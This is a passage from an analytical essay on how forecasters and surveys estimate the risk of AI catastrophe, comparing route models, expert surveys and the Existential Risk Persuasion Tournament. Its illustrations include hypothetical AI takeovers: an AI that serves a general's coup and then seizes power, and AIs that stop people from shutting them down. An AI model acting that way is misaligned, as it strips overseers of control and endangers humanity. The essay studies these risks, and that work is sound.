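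Misuse by terrorists is much harder to find in the later layers, alignment and oversight. The arguments there concern an AI whose own goals bring it into conflict with people. An obedient AI working for a terrorist has no such goals until the terrorist supplies them, and the terrorist is also the person best placed to switch it off. A reader could count this as a failure of both layers, but the paper doesn't discuss how likely such a failure is. A footnote adds that if a fairly weak AI gives a strong terrorist group the last bit of help it needs, one might say that something other than AI destroyed humanity.

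The paper's estimate mostly leaves out war between humans. Rivalry appears as a reason why bans fail, and a struggle between people and millions of AIs running the economy and weapons systems would count as AI risk. Nuclear war and pandemics are treated as separate threats. Cappelen and colleagues suggest that a fuller model could take the overall chance that humanity doesn't survive and subtract the chance that something other than AI is responsible. That would require a rule for attributing mixed cases, such as a nuclear war that starts because an AI misreads a radar screen. The paper leaves these complications for the reader to work out.

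### Four scores and a placeholder

Sienicki and Sienicki's October 2026 framework was designed to cover several routes in one structure. It scores four pathways separately: autonomous misalignment, misuse, organisational failure and competition. War between states has no score of its own and would come mainly under competition.

Every pathway's score depends on how capable the AI is, what outside systems it can reach, and how weak the safeguards are. The misalignment score also depends on the system's autonomy, persistence and strategic competence, and on how far its behaviour departs from what people intended. The misuse score adds the severity of the harmful use, the organisational failure score adds the organisation's vulnerability, and the competition score adds the pressure to deploy.

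The four scores (written ρ) go into a combining function:

ρ(catastrophe) = Φ(ρ(misalignment), ρ(misuse), ρ(organisation), ρ(competition))

Sienicki and Sienicki call Φ a placeholder for whatever the true relationships are, and they don't specify any. They don't assume that the pathways are exclusive or independent, because competition may weaken safeguards, a badly run organisation may give AI too much access, and a person misusing AI may be using an autonomous system. The scores are not probabilities, and there is no rule for converting them into one.

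Even with Φ left blank, the shared inputs partly link the four scores, since a war that weakens safeguards can raise all of them at once. That creates a risk of double counting, because the same war also adds to the pressure to deploy. Sienicki and Sienicki note that competition often works through other mechanisms and is not always a separate starting point, so anyone who fills in Φ will have to avoid counting competition twice.

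They also note that a forecaster can add up expected losses, such as the expected number of deaths from each kind of disaster, even when the disasters influence each other. This works only if the forecaster counts each death once and estimates each loss with those influences included. To get the probability of at least one catastrophe, the forecaster can't simply add the separate probabilities, but must also subtract the overlap.

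### What a positive interaction term means

Sienicki and Sienicki do write down a form for interactions, but inside a single pathway's score. For pathway k it is:

ρₖ = σ(b₀ + Σ bᵢzᵢ + Σ bᵢⱼzᵢzⱼ), where σ(u) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵘ)

The z's are inputs such as capability and access. Each bᵢ is the weight on one input, and each pair of inputs has an extra weight, bᵢⱼ, that applies when both are present. The logistic function, σ, converts the sum into a score between 0 and 1. Its curve is steep in the middle and flat at both ends.

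Because of the flat ends, they warn that a positive bᵢⱼ need not mean that two factors do more harm together than the sum of the harm each does alone. In the illustration below, two factors each add 2 to the sum inside the function, and having both adds a further 0.5. The rows differ only in the starting value, b₀.

| Illustrative starting value | Neither factor | One factor | Both factors |
|---|---|---|---|
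| 0 | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| −6 | 0.002 | 0.018 | 0.18 |

Starting from 0, each factor alone raises the score by 0.38. Together they raise it by 0.49, well below the sum of 0.76, because the score nears its maximum. Starting from −6, the two together raise it by almost six times the sum of their separate effects. The interaction weight is the same positive number in both rows.

The curve can produce an interaction even when the weight is zero. Without the extra 0.5, the score for both factors in the bottom row would be 0.12, still nearly four times the increase that adding predicts. To tell whether war amplifies the risk from misaligned AI, one therefore has to compare the outputs rather than rely on the sign of a coefficient.

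The logistic form also has a limitation for hybrid catastrophes, in which failures on two routes are harmless separately but fatal together. Its score never reaches exactly zero, so it cannot represent either failure alone as harmless without an additional rule. Multiplying all the inputs has the opposite problem, because a zero for any input makes the whole score zero, even for a pathway that doesn't depend on that input. Sienicki and Sienicki reject multiplication as a general rule for that reason. They have not fitted their own equation to any data.

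### Models with numbers and models with arrows

A Bayesian network is the obvious tool for filling the gap. It is a diagram of variables joined by arrows, and each variable has a table giving its probabilities for every combination of values of the variables that point to it. If an arrow ran from "major war" to "AI takeover", the takeover table would hold one probability for wartime and another for peacetime, information that most p(doom) estimates lack.

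In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), Barrett and colleagues build networks of this kind and use them to estimate the expected annual losses from cyberattacks such as ransomware. They make estimates both for attackers with the best AI available at the time and for attackers whose AI has mastered the benchmarks that serve as warning signs. They justify a form of independence between the steps of an attack on the grounds that every step must succeed for the attack to succeed. The work is fully quantitative but covers only one kind of misuse. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026), which proposes Bayesian networks for deciding when cyber risk has become intolerable, also covers only one route.

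The Modeling Transformative AI Risks project had a wider aim. Its summary report, *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022), maps the main hypotheses and disagreements about catastrophic AI risk, and how they connect, in software that can accept probability estimates. A race to build advanced AI is one of the inputs, but the main outputs are a takeover by misaligned AI and a more gradual loss of control, both of which belong to the misalignment route. The team ended the model at these "points of no return" and explained in *Modeling failure modes of high level machine intelligence* that the catastrophe that follows could play out in too many ways to model in detail.

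Meyer (2025), in *Automating the Modelling of Transformative Artificial Intelligence Risks*, followed this up with a tool that uses language models to turn a written argument into a Bayesian network, including its probabilities. His main demonstration uses Carlsmith's argument, so the network has probabilities for its links but covers only one route. The tool could in principle process an argument about several routes if someone wrote one with probabilities.

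Work that does cover several routes tends to go no further than diagrams. Chin, who aimed to map pathways rather than measure them, drew a flowchart for each of six risks, including misuse, loss of control and geopolitical conflict. No arrows connect one risk to another. Wisakanto and colleagues adapted a method from nuclear and aerospace engineering in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025). Assessors using their method trace hazards through to social harms and place each risk in a band. Wisakanto and colleagues acknowledge that current methods often analyse pathways one at a time, and suggest Bayesian networks as a later improvement for pathways that overlap.

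| Model | Routes covered | What links one route to another |
|---|---|---|
| Cappelen and colleagues | Misalignment and some misuse | Nothing separate; the numbers link layers of safety |
| Sienicki and Sienicki | Misalignment, misuse, organisational failure, competition | An unspecified function |
| Barrett and colleagues | Cyber misuse | Nothing; the numbers are within one route |
| MTAIR | Misalignment, with races as an input | Arrows, with room for numbers |
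| Meyer | Misalignment, in the main example | Nothing; the numbers are within one route |
| Chin | Six risks | Nothing; each has its own flowchart |
| Wisakanto and colleagues | Many hazards | Bayesian networks, as future work |

Several of these models could include an interaction between routes, but none gives a number for one. Other models may, but people who build such models describe the same gap. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a workshop of 22 experts, reports that most current models treat their parameters as independent, an assumption it calls "rarely justified". For instance, an AI that is good at writing malware is probably also good at evading detection. The paper adds that many methods may in effect give lower bounds, because they cover only some possible scenarios.

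Part of the difficulty is the number of terms. Five parameters make 10 pairs, and ten make 45. For Sienicki and Sienicki's four pathways, each of which either leads to catastrophe or doesn't, a complete description takes 15 probabilities, 11 of which concern combinations. Feedback adds to the difficulty because the arrows in a standard Bayesian network cannot form a loop, yet war may hasten the deployment of AI that then escalates the war. A modeller can represent this by giving each variable a separate copy for every period, but that requires many more numbers.

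Jackson and colleagues warn that these extra parameters can be so uncertain that they defeat the purpose of adding them. This is a good argument for small models, but a weaker one for having no links at all, since leaving out the arrow from war to takeover means assuming that a takeover is equally likely in war and peace. A single link required only three numbers in the earlier example of 1,000 futures.

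## Expert surveys: a single total, or shares for each scenario

Modeling how the routes interact takes a lot of work, which surveys leave to the respondents. Respondents either give one probability for catastrophe, or assume a catastrophe has happened and divide the probability among several scenarios.

Two surveys reported in 2026 show how worried people are, but not which routes worry them. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half of the AI researchers in one survey favour slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI. Someone could hold that view because of misalignment, misuse, war or all three. Kestin and Soares asked their Harvard audience for a probability, and the average answer before the talk was 50.5%. They adapted their question from a 2023 survey of AI researchers, whose average was 16.2%. They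 list several likely reasons for the gap, including a self-selected audience, the word "unimpeded", and more than two years of progress in AI.

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, ran the 2023 survey. It ran another in 2024, but its October 2025 *FAQ* on its methods still described the results as "coming soon". The detailed figures therefore come from 2023, when AI was far less capable.

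### Three versions of one question

In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed people who had published at six leading AI venues the year before. They emailed 18,459 working addresses and offered $50 for taking part, and 2,778 people (15%) answered at least one question, according to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023).

Near the end of the survey, each respondent received one of three questions, chosen at random, about the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The questions differed in the cause or the deadline.

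| Cause named in the question | Respondents | Median | Mean | Gave 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Future AI advances" | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| "Future AI advances", within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |
| "Human inability to control future advanced AI systems" | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |

The means are much higher than the medians because a minority of respondents gave very high probabilities.

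Respondents answered the general question, in the top row, with a single total, so there is no overlap to subtract. The question included no rule for attributing a catastrophe to AI, so respondents had to decide for themselves whether AI advances would be "causing" a nuclear war that began with an AI system's false alarm.

Most respondents probably didn't think about such cases for long. The survey took about 15 minutes, and only 10.3% said they had been particularly interested in the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. A different survey, reported in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), found that many AI experts have had little exposure to the core concepts of AI safety.

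Some evidence suggests that respondents had misuse in mind as well as misalignment. When Grace and colleagues asked 1,345 of them to rate their concern about 11 scenarios, 73% expressed substantial or extreme concern about AI helping dangerous groups make powerful tools such as engineered viruses. Fewer were that concerned about a powerful AI with badly set goals causing a catastrophe. But the ratings don't separate how likely respondents thought a scenario was from how bad they thought it would be, so nobody can turn them into probabilities for each route.

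The endpoint may also have affected which routes respondents thought of. AI Impacts points out that "extinction" and "disempowerment" may suggest different causes. Extinction might bring to mind a virus, for example, and disempowerment a machine takeover or a permanent dictatorship.

Critics of the survey more often object that people who already worry about AI were more likely to answer it, but that probably doesn't explain the median. The invitation didn't mention risk, and the median was still 5% among respondents who had thought about the subject only a little or very little.

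### A part that came out larger than the whole

The general question covers every catastrophe that the control question covers, because if people fail to control an advanced AI system and it kills everyone, AI advances have caused human extinction. It also covers catastrophes in which the AI does exactly what its users want. Its probability therefore can't be lower than the control question's, but its median estimate was half as high and its mean was 3.2 percentage points lower.

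The same thing happened in 2022, when AI Impacts put the two questions to much smaller groups. The medians were again 5% for AI advances in general and 10% for inability to control AI, and the means were 15.7% and 20.5%.

Each respondent saw at most one version, so this result could have arisen without anyone contradicting themselves. If everyone had answered both questions consistently, each person's figure for loss of control would have been no higher than their figure for AI in general, and the same would have been true of the medians and means.

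Even if the wording made no difference, chance could put more pessimists in one group than the other, but it would produce a gap of 3.2 points or more between groups of the 2023 sizes less than 1% of the time. This is a rough calculation from the published means and standard deviations. The 2022 gap is weaker evidence, since chance would produce one that large about 8% of the time.

The medians, 5% for the general question and 10% for the question about control, exaggerate the difference between the two groups. In the journal version of the paper (2025), Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report that 47% of those asked the general question and 51% of those asked about control gave a probability of at least 10%. Because people tend to answer in round numbers, this gap of about four percentage points was enough to move the median from 5% to 10%.

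The wording probably explains much of the remaining difference. People often find an event more likely when someone spells out how it could happen, an effect psychologists call unpacking. "Human inability to control future advanced AI systems" describes much of how a disaster could happen, while "future AI advances" might bring to mind better medical scans.

Some respondents may also have misread the control question as a conditional one, about how likely extinction would be if humans couldn't control AI. Suppose someone sees a 30% chance of losing control and a one-in-three chance that this leads to extinction or disempowerment. They should answer 10%, but if they misread the question they will answer 33%. It isn't possible to tell from the survey how many people did this.

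The form of a question can matter even when the same people answer. Nearly all respondents also divided 100% among five long-run effects of machines that outperform humans at every task, assuming such machines will exist. The average probability for "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" was 9%. That assumption should raise the risk if it has any effect, but the averages for the three extinction questions were higher, at 14% to 19%. Perhaps some respondents didn't count disempowerment as extremely bad, or perhaps having to divide 100% among five outcomes left less for the worst one.

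### Subtracting one survey figure from another

The risk from misuse and conflict can't be worked out by subtracting the answer to the control question from the answer to the general question. The general question gives the total risk and the control question gives something close to the risk from misalignment, so the difference should be the risk from everything else. But the difference is negative, at minus 5 percentage points using the medians and minus 3.2 using the means.

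A small positive probability would have been more misleading than a negative one, which is at least an obvious mistake. Suppose, for illustration, that researchers actually put the total at 16% and loss of control at 10%, but the wording of the control question raises their answers to 14%. Subtraction then leaves 2% for everything else, when the right figure is 6%. Someone could cite that plausible 2% as evidence that AI researchers aren't worried about misuse.

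Even if wording didn't affect the answers, subtraction wouldn't give the route probability for misuse or conflict, because it removes every catastrophe in which humans lost control of AI, including wartime takeovers. In the earlier illustration with 1,000 futures, subtraction would leave 2% for conflict instead of 6%.

AI Impacts draws a safer conclusion from the three questions, claiming only that the total risk is at least 5%, which the answers to all three support. If one group puts the risk from a specific version of the problem at 5% or more, the risk from all versions together must be at least 5%. But the same reasoning applied to the control question, which had a median of 10%, implies a total of at least 10%, twice the median answer when respondents were asked for the total directly.

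A better survey would ask each person for the total and the part together, so they could see and correct any contradiction between them. Lifland did something like this in his review of Carlsmith's argument.

### Six options for one catastrophe

The other kind of survey assumes that the catastrophe has happened. For *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, Clarke, Carlier and Schuett asked researchers who worked on AI safety or governance how likely each of six scenarios was, supposing that an existential catastrophe due to AI had occurred. They contacted 135 researchers in August 2020, and 75 replied.

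| Option | What happens |
|---|---|
| Superintelligence | A single AI system with hostile goals quickly becomes capable of dominating the world |
| Influence-seeking AIs | Several AIs, accidentally trained to seek influence, cause human extinction or take all influence over the future from humans |
| Easy-to-measure goals | AIs pursue what is easy to measure instead of what people care about, and humans permanently lose some influence over the future |
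| War | People's deliberate actions in a war that AI has made worse cause a catastrophe that would not have happened without AI |
| Misuse | Someone intentionally misuses AI, except in a war that would not have happened without AI |
| Other | Any other scenario |

The median for each of the five named scenarios was between 10% and 12.5%, and the median for "other" was 20%. Respondents disagreed a lot despite these similar medians. Every scenario had at least one respondent who gave it 70% or more, and 96% of respondents gave at least one scenario 10% or less. Their confidence was also low, with a median of 2 on a scale from 0, for answers picked at random, to 6, for the certainty of a fair dice roll.

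The top three scenarios in the table all belong to the misalignment route. Their medians add up to between 30% and 37.5%, but when Clarke and his co-authors added up each respondent's three answers, the median total was 50%. Both results can be correct, because the sum of the medians need not equal the median of the sums. If three respondents each put 50% on misalignment, divided as 40%, 5% and 5%, and each favours a different scenario, the median for every scenario is 5% and those medians add up to only 15%.

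Adding the published medians would therefore make misalignment look much less important than these researchers thought it was. Assigning the other 50% to misuse and conflict would also be a mistake, because some of it went to "other", which could include further kinds of misalignment. Some respondents described their "other" scenarios in comments, and most of those scenarios had never appeared in a public write-up.

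The survey's broad definition of an AI catastrophe also widened the "other" category, because it included outcomes that don't require a hostile AI, a war or a criminal. These were disasters that a well-behaved AI would have prevented, and futures in which humanity survives but uses AI so poorly that it falls drastically and permanently short of its potential.

That breadth makes it hard to find a suitable total to multiply the shares by. The 5% or 16.2% from the 2023 survey is an imperfect substitute because it came from different people, three years later, and covers only extinction and severe disempowerment. The 2020 respondents might have given a considerably higher total under their own definition. If so, multiplying the 2023 figure by their 50% share would understate their implied probability of misalignment catastrophe.

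### A coup that fits three options

Suppose a general in the world's most powerful country uses AI to carry out a coup. The AI runs the drones, surveillance and communications, and obeys every order until the coup has succeeded. Then it locks the general out and keeps power permanently. This catastrophe requires both a human willing to misuse AI and an AI with aims of its own.

The misuse option covers the beginning of this story, since the general intentionally misused AI and an existential catastrophe followed. But a respondent who thinks of misuse as AI doing what a bad person wants might reject that option, because the general did not want the catastrophe.

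The superintelligence scenario matches the ending, in which one hostile system rules the world, but it involves an AI that quickly becomes capable enough to take over by itself, whereas this one needed somebody to give it an army. The option for influence-seeking AIs would fit only if the general had used several systems. The coup isn't a war between humans in any ordinary sense, and the immediate cause of the catastrophe is the AI's decision to keep power rather than a deliberate human action, so the only option left is "other".

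A careful respondent could therefore choose misuse, superintelligence or "other". Each choice keeps the coup in the total but omits at least one of its two causes. A respondent could also split the probability evenly between misuse and superintelligence, but then both shares would understate how often each cause contributes.

The form has attribution rules for some other mixed cases. The option for easy-to-measure goals excludes any future in which either of the other two misalignment scenarios also occurs, and the misuse option excludes misuse in wars that AI caused. The form has no rule for a catastrophe that involves both misuse and misalignment.

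The rule that separates misuse from war also leaves some overlap. For example, two countries might fight a war over territory that would have happened even without AI, and one of them might release a pathogen that AI helped design, wiping out humanity. This fits the war option, because AI made the war worse and the catastrophe wouldn't have happened without AI. It also fits the misuse option, which excludes only wars that AI brought about. Careful respondents could therefore classify the same catastrophe as war, misuse or both.

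The published averages may reflect this overlap, which Clarke and his co-authors acknowledged as a weakness. The mean was between 15% and 18% for each of the five named scenarios and 25% for "other", so the six means add up to between 100% and 115%. They would total exactly 100% if everyone had answered for all six scenarios and their answers had added up to 100%. Overlap could explain any excess. So could the instruction to skip any scenario a respondent had thought about for less than an hour, because it means the averages come from slightly different groups.

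### Why shares can't show amplification

Better-defined categories would fix the overlap, but they wouldn't show whether one route makes another more likely. The following table compares the earlier illustrative world, where 200 of the 1,000 futures include a major war, with a second world. Any AI takeover counts under "takeover", even if it happens during a war.

| Illustrative futures | War makes a takeover four times as likely | War makes no difference to takeovers |
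|---|---|---|
| Takeovers in the 800 peaceful futures | 40 (5%) | 64 (8%) |
| Takeovers in the 200 futures with a war | 40 (20%) | 16 (8%) |
| Wars in which weapons destroy civilisation | 20 | 20 |
| All catastrophes | 100 | 100 |
| Share for takeover | 80% | 80% |
| Share for war | 20% | 20% |

Respondents who understood their own world perfectly would fill in the form identically in both worlds, but preventing wars would do more good in the left-hand one. There, peace would cut the number of catastrophes from 100 to 50, because takeovers would happen in 5% of all 1,000 futures and nobody would die from the weapons. In the right-hand world, peace would cut the number only to 80. A reader who used war's 20% share to estimate the benefit of peace would be right about the right-hand world but would greatly underestimate the benefit in the left-hand one.

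Measuring amplification takes two further numbers. One is s, the share of takeovers that happen during a war. The other is w, the share of all futures that include a war. The factor by which war multiplies the risk of a takeover is then:

[s / (1 − s)] ÷ [w / (1 − w)]

In the left-hand world, s is 50% and w is 20%, so the factor is 1 ÷ 0.25 = 4. In the right-hand world, s and w are both 20%, so the factor is 1.

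A form that let respondents tick several boxes for one catastrophe could supply s but not w, because w includes wars that end without an existential catastrophe, and this kind of survey assumes that a catastrophe has happened. The researchers would have to ask separately how likely a major war is.

In the comments on *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, Maxime Riche used the shares from the 2020 results to estimate how much different kinds of work could reduce the risk. He estimated that work on cooperation was about half as valuable as work on the hardest alignment problems, judged only by the size of the problem. Clarke doubted that the shares could support such a comparison, partly because the scenarios overlap and partly because some kinds of cooperation would probably make both war and catastrophic misalignment less likely. Riche replied that the overlap between the misalignment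 scenarios and the other two didn't seem very large.

The survey can't settle their disagreement. Riche could be right that few catastrophes belong to both groups, but cooperation would still be worth more than its share suggests if it also made peacetime takeovers less likely. For example, less rivalry between countries could give developers more time for testing, even if no war would have broken out.

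Another commenter asked whether respondents who thought one scenario likely also tended to think another likely, and Clarke reported only weak correlations. These correlations measure whether people who worry about war also worry about misuse, not whether a war would make misuse more likely.

### An early survey with causes and a total

In 2022, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament asked the same people to estimate both the risk from separate causes and the total risk, but the idea is older. *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) describes an informal survey at a conference in Oxford, where participants estimated the chance that various disasters would cause human extinction before 2100. The median was 5% for superintelligent AI, 5% for weapons made with molecular nanotechnology, 4% for all wars, 2% for an engineered pandemic and 1% for nuclear wars. Three other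 causes had medians of 0.5% or less. The median for the overall risk of extinction was 19%.

The participants' median estimate was lower for nuclear wars than for all wars, so they avoided the reversal that AI Impacts found later. Both questions were on the same list, which made it easy to see that all wars include nuclear wars.

The eight medians add up to about 17.6%, or 16.6% without nuclear wars, which the figure for all wars already includes. The lower sum is 2.4 percentage points below the total. The listed causes overlap, because the survey asked about people killed "by" superintelligent AI and people killed "in" all wars, so if an AI exterminated humanity during a war, the deaths would count under both. Causes missing from the list, such as the totalitarian world government and climate disasters that several participants suggested, would then have to account for more than 2.4 points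 to reach the same total. Medians don't add up reliably either, so the small gap is poor evidence that the overlap was small.

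## The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament: causes asked separately from the total

Fourteen years after the Oxford survey, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a similar exercise with more people, more time and prize money. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, held from June to October 2022, had 169 participants, made up of 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Of the experts, 32 specialized in AI and the rest in nuclear weapons, biology, climate or long-run risks in general. Participants estimated the probability of disaster from AI, nuclear weapons and natural events separately, and also the total probability of disaster from any cause.

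The estimates for the separate causes add up to less than the estimate for the total. Interaction between causes could produce this difference, but so could several other things.

### Rewarding forecasts about 2100

Over four stages, participants made forecasts, discussed them in teams, wrote up the arguments and revised their numbers. Superforecasters and experts debated each other only in the later stages. The Institute gave prizes for good written rationales as well as for accuracy.

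Accuracy was harder to reward for outcomes that won't be known until 2100, so for dates after 2030 the Institute used reciprocal scoring. Each participant gave a forecast and also predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would forecast, and the closest predictions scored highest. Someone who privately put the chance of human extinction from AI at 10% could still score well by predicting that superforecasters would say 0.4%.

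Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the Institute, cites evidence that people who score well this way are also better at short-range forecasting. It is unclear whether that extends to forecasts for 2100. The best scorers gave lower probabilities of extinction by AI by 2100. The top fifth of superforecasters had a median of 0.088%, compared with 0.38% for all superforecasters. The top fifth of AI experts (only five people) had a median of 0.24%, compared with 3% for all AI experts.

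The superforecasters' advantage is a weak reason to prefer the lower numbers, because it came from predicting other superforecasters, a fairly small social group whose members have often discussed forecasts together. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) also found that the people most worried about AI overestimated how worried others were, which lowers a reciprocal score whether or not AI is dangerous.

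Reciprocal scoring also didn't directly reward participants for making their own answers consistent. A forecaster could predict everyone else's estimates well and still give a total that didn't fit their own estimates for the separate causes.

### What the AI figures cover

These are the median forecasts for AI by 2100:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe: more than 10% of humans die within five years | 2.13% | 12% |
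| Extinction: fewer than 5,000 humans remain | 0.38% | 3% |

The expert figures come from about 30 people, who may not be typical of AI researchers. About 42% of all the experts in the tournament, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, which takes existential risk seriously.

The tournament defined both outcomes by deaths, so they leave out any future in which AI permanently takes power and most people live. One team argued that if AIs did get involved in human affairs, they would be more likely to control people than destroy them, because people could be a useful resource. That is a reason to give extinction a lower probability, but Carlsmith would count a future in which AIs control people as disempowerment.

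The threshold of 5,000 survivors lowers the forecasts further. Several teams pointed out that an AI would have to hunt down people in deserts, on small islands and in uncontacted tribes, and would have little reason to do so. The superforecasters' 0.38% and Carlsmith's original 5% are therefore estimates of quite different outcomes, and their deadlines also differ.

AI was a single category in the tournament, with no separate figures for misalignment, misuse or conflict. The teams' rationales show that participants considered all three. Some described an AI that stops people from shutting it down so that it can keep maximising its reward. Others thought one careless actor might be enough to create such a system, or that rival AI systems might fight over the future and wipe out humans as a by-product. One team imagined a badly supervised military program that builds a computer virus to start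 a nuclear war against a hostile country. After passing its test, the virus decides to attempt the real attack.

The rationales also include interactions that would reduce the risk. War or sabotage could destroy the server farm that an advanced AI runs on. If an AI began taking over mines and chip factories, the armed forces of several nuclear powers might try to stop it. AI might make a nuclear first strike harder, or help scientists develop countermeasures to engineered diseases. Some participants had considered how one danger affects another, but their rationales don't show how much this changed their estimates.

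### Where an AI-started nuclear war belongs

In the short version of the extinction question, forecasters estimated the probability that AI would "cause human extinction or reduce the global population below 5,000". Hadshar's account doesn't reproduce the detailed rules for what counts as caused by AI, which are in a spreadsheet released with the tournament's code and data in the Forecasting Research Institute's *xpt-lib*. Without those rules, there is only indirect evidence of how the question treats mixed cases.

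The best evidence is the matching question about nuclear catastrophe, which had a detailed rule. Deaths counted only if nuclear weapons were their direct or "proximate" cause, whether through the explosions or a nuclear winter. The weapons were a proximate cause if the disaster would have been impossible, or extremely unlikely, "but for" their substantial involvement within the year before it. If they could have failed to work without making the disaster much less likely, they were not a proximate cause.

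Suppose an AI system misreads a radar screen and launches nuclear missiles, starting a war that kills a fifth of humanity. The war counts as a nuclear catastrophe because without the weapons those people would have lived, and the nuclear rule doesn't exclude wars that AI starts. If the AI question used the same test, the war would also count as an AI catastrophe, because without the AI's mistake there would have been no launch.

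The 2022 tournament probably used a similar rule, though the evidence is indirect. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024), a later study by the same institute, defined extinction by AI as a fall in population below 5,000 with AI as "a proximate cause", which allows for other causes.

An AI-designed pathogen is harder to classify. If terrorists could not have made it without AI, a "but for" test would count the pandemic under both AI and engineered pathogens. If they could have made it anyway and AI only saved them a few weeks, the pandemic would count only under engineered pathogens. The participants' rationales include pathogens that AI releases, on purpose or by accident, among the ways AI could cause a catastrophe.

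People don't always follow such rules when they forecast, and this could affect how the risks compare. Superforecasters put the probability of catastrophe by 2100 at 4% for nuclear weapons and 2.13% for AI. Suppose, for illustration, that a quarter of the nuclear risk comes from wars started by AI, and that forecasters counted it only under nuclear weapons. Counting that quarter under AI as well would raise the AI figure to 3.13%. Moving it to AI entirely would also lower the nuclear figure to 3%, reversing the ranking. The total would be the same in every case.

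The heading under which a risk is counted could also affect spending. In a survey after the tournament, participants divided an imaginary $50 billion among the risks, and superforecasters gave the largest share to nuclear risk and the second largest to AI. Keeping AI out of missile launch systems would be a sensible use of either share.

### Adding up the causes

The table compares the superforecasters' medians for separate causes with their medians for the total. All the figures are for 2100.

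| Cause | Extinction | Catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 0.38% | 2.13% |
| Nuclear weapons | 0.074% | 4% |
| Pathogens, engineered and natural | 0.012% | 1.8% |
| Other natural causes | 0.0043% | 0.05% |
| Sum of the causes | 0.47% | 7.98% |
| Total, asked separately | 1% | 9.05% |

The figures for pathogens come from a single survey that the Institute ran after the tournament, because its funders worried that discussing engineered diseases in the tournament might spread dangerous ideas. Most participants answered, but they didn't debate these questions in teams or revise their answers.

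The four causes add up to about half of the total for extinction and almost nine-tenths of the total for catastrophe. For one forecaster whose answers were perfectly consistent, the relationship would be:

total = sum of the listed causes − double counting + causes not on the list

Overlap between AI and nuclear weapons would make the total smaller than the sum of the separate estimates, but here the total is larger. Some overlap may still exist if other factors raise the total by more than the overlap lowers it.

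Amplification wouldn't produce a gap between the sum of the separate causes and the total in a consistent set of answers, because a forecaster who averages properly over war and peace includes it in both.

Hybrid catastrophes, which need two failures together, could widen the gap only if forecasters overlooked them when considering each cause but remembered them when considering the total. A consistent forecaster would include a catastrophe that needs both AI and nuclear weapons twice in the sum, because it counts under both causes in a "but for" test. It is possible that forecasters were inconsistent in this way, but their answers would look the same if they had remembered something else when considering the total.

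The threshold for catastrophe could also keep a combined disaster from counting under any single cause. Suppose a nuclear war killed 6% of humanity and an AI-run attack on power and water supplies killed another 6% within the same five years. The total would pass 10%, though neither cause did alone.

A simpler explanation for the higher total is that the table omits some causes, such as climate change, wars without nuclear weapons, and technologies that nobody has invented yet. Another is that forecasters answered inconsistently. A forecaster whose causes add up to 0.47% might write 1% for the total because it is a round number that seems suitably small.

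### Why medians do not add

Taking medians can create a gap by itself, as it did in the 2020 survey, even when the causes don't interact, the list of causes is complete and each person's answers are consistent. In this illustration, three forecasters each worry about a different cause.

| Illustrative forecaster | AI | Nuclear weapons | Pathogens | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3% | 0% | 0% | 3% |
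| Second | 0% | 3% | 0% | 3% |
| Third | 0% | 0% | 3% | 3% |
| Median | 0% | 0% | 0% | 3% |

The medians for the causes add up to zero because each leaves out the one person who worries about that cause.

Adding the medians can also give too high a total. If each forecaster instead gave 3% to a different pair of the three causes and 0% to the third, every cause would have a median of 3%. The medians would add up to 9%, although each forecaster's total would be only 6%.

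Medians are especially unreliable here because participants disagreed so much. Among superforecasters who gave a nonzero probability of AI extinction by 2100, the highest estimate was about 100 billion times the lowest.

Means don't have this problem, because if every forecaster's total equals the sum of their forecasts for each cause, the mean total equals the sum of the mean forecasts for each cause. The Forecasting Research Institute released anonymized individual forecasts, so the mean total can be compared with that sum. The next table covers superforecasters and experts together, converts each forecast for 2100 into a yearly risk of extinction, and leaves out answers of exactly zero.

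| Yearly risk of extinction | AI | Nuclear weapons | Natural causes | Sum | Any cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.0129% | 0.0013% | 0.0001% | 0.014% | 0.029% |
| Mean | 0.120% | 0.021% | 0.008% | 0.149% | 0.165% |

The medians for the separate causes again add up to about half of the median for the total, but the means add up to about 90% of the mean for the total. Most of the shortfall in the medians therefore probably comes from using medians instead of means. This conclusion is tentative because a few very worried participants have a large effect on the means. One participant, whose answer implies about a 96% chance of extinction by 2100, accounts for roughly a sixth of the mean for extinction from any cause.

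The remaining tenth doesn't measure interaction either, because pathogens are missing from these figures, slightly different numbers of people answered each question, and converting to yearly risks can create a gap by itself. For example, if someone gives AI a 50% chance of causing extinction by 2100, nuclear weapons 5%, and the two together 55%, their answers are consistent. But when converted to yearly risks, the two causes add up to 0.95%, while the total is 1.02%.

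The format of the question may matter even more. In a companion survey, the Institute asked members of the public for the probability of human extinction by 2100. When they answered in percentages, the median was 5%. When they answered in odds, after seeing examples of very unlikely events, the median was 1 in 30 million, more than a million times lower. Because the odds format and the examples were introduced together, it isn't clear how much each contributed to the drop.

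The comparison covered only the public. The format probably affected superforecasters and experts less, because superforecasters are more used to working with probabilities and many of the experts already had considered views. But the gap between 0.47% and 1% is tiny next to the effect found in the public, so even a much weaker effect could produce all of it.

### The condition that was missing

The tournament had no conditional questions about AI extinction, but the survey afterwards included some that were conditional on artificial general intelligence (AGI) arriving by 2070. In the survey, AGI meant cheap AI that can fully substitute for human labour, or AI that transforms the world just as profoundly.

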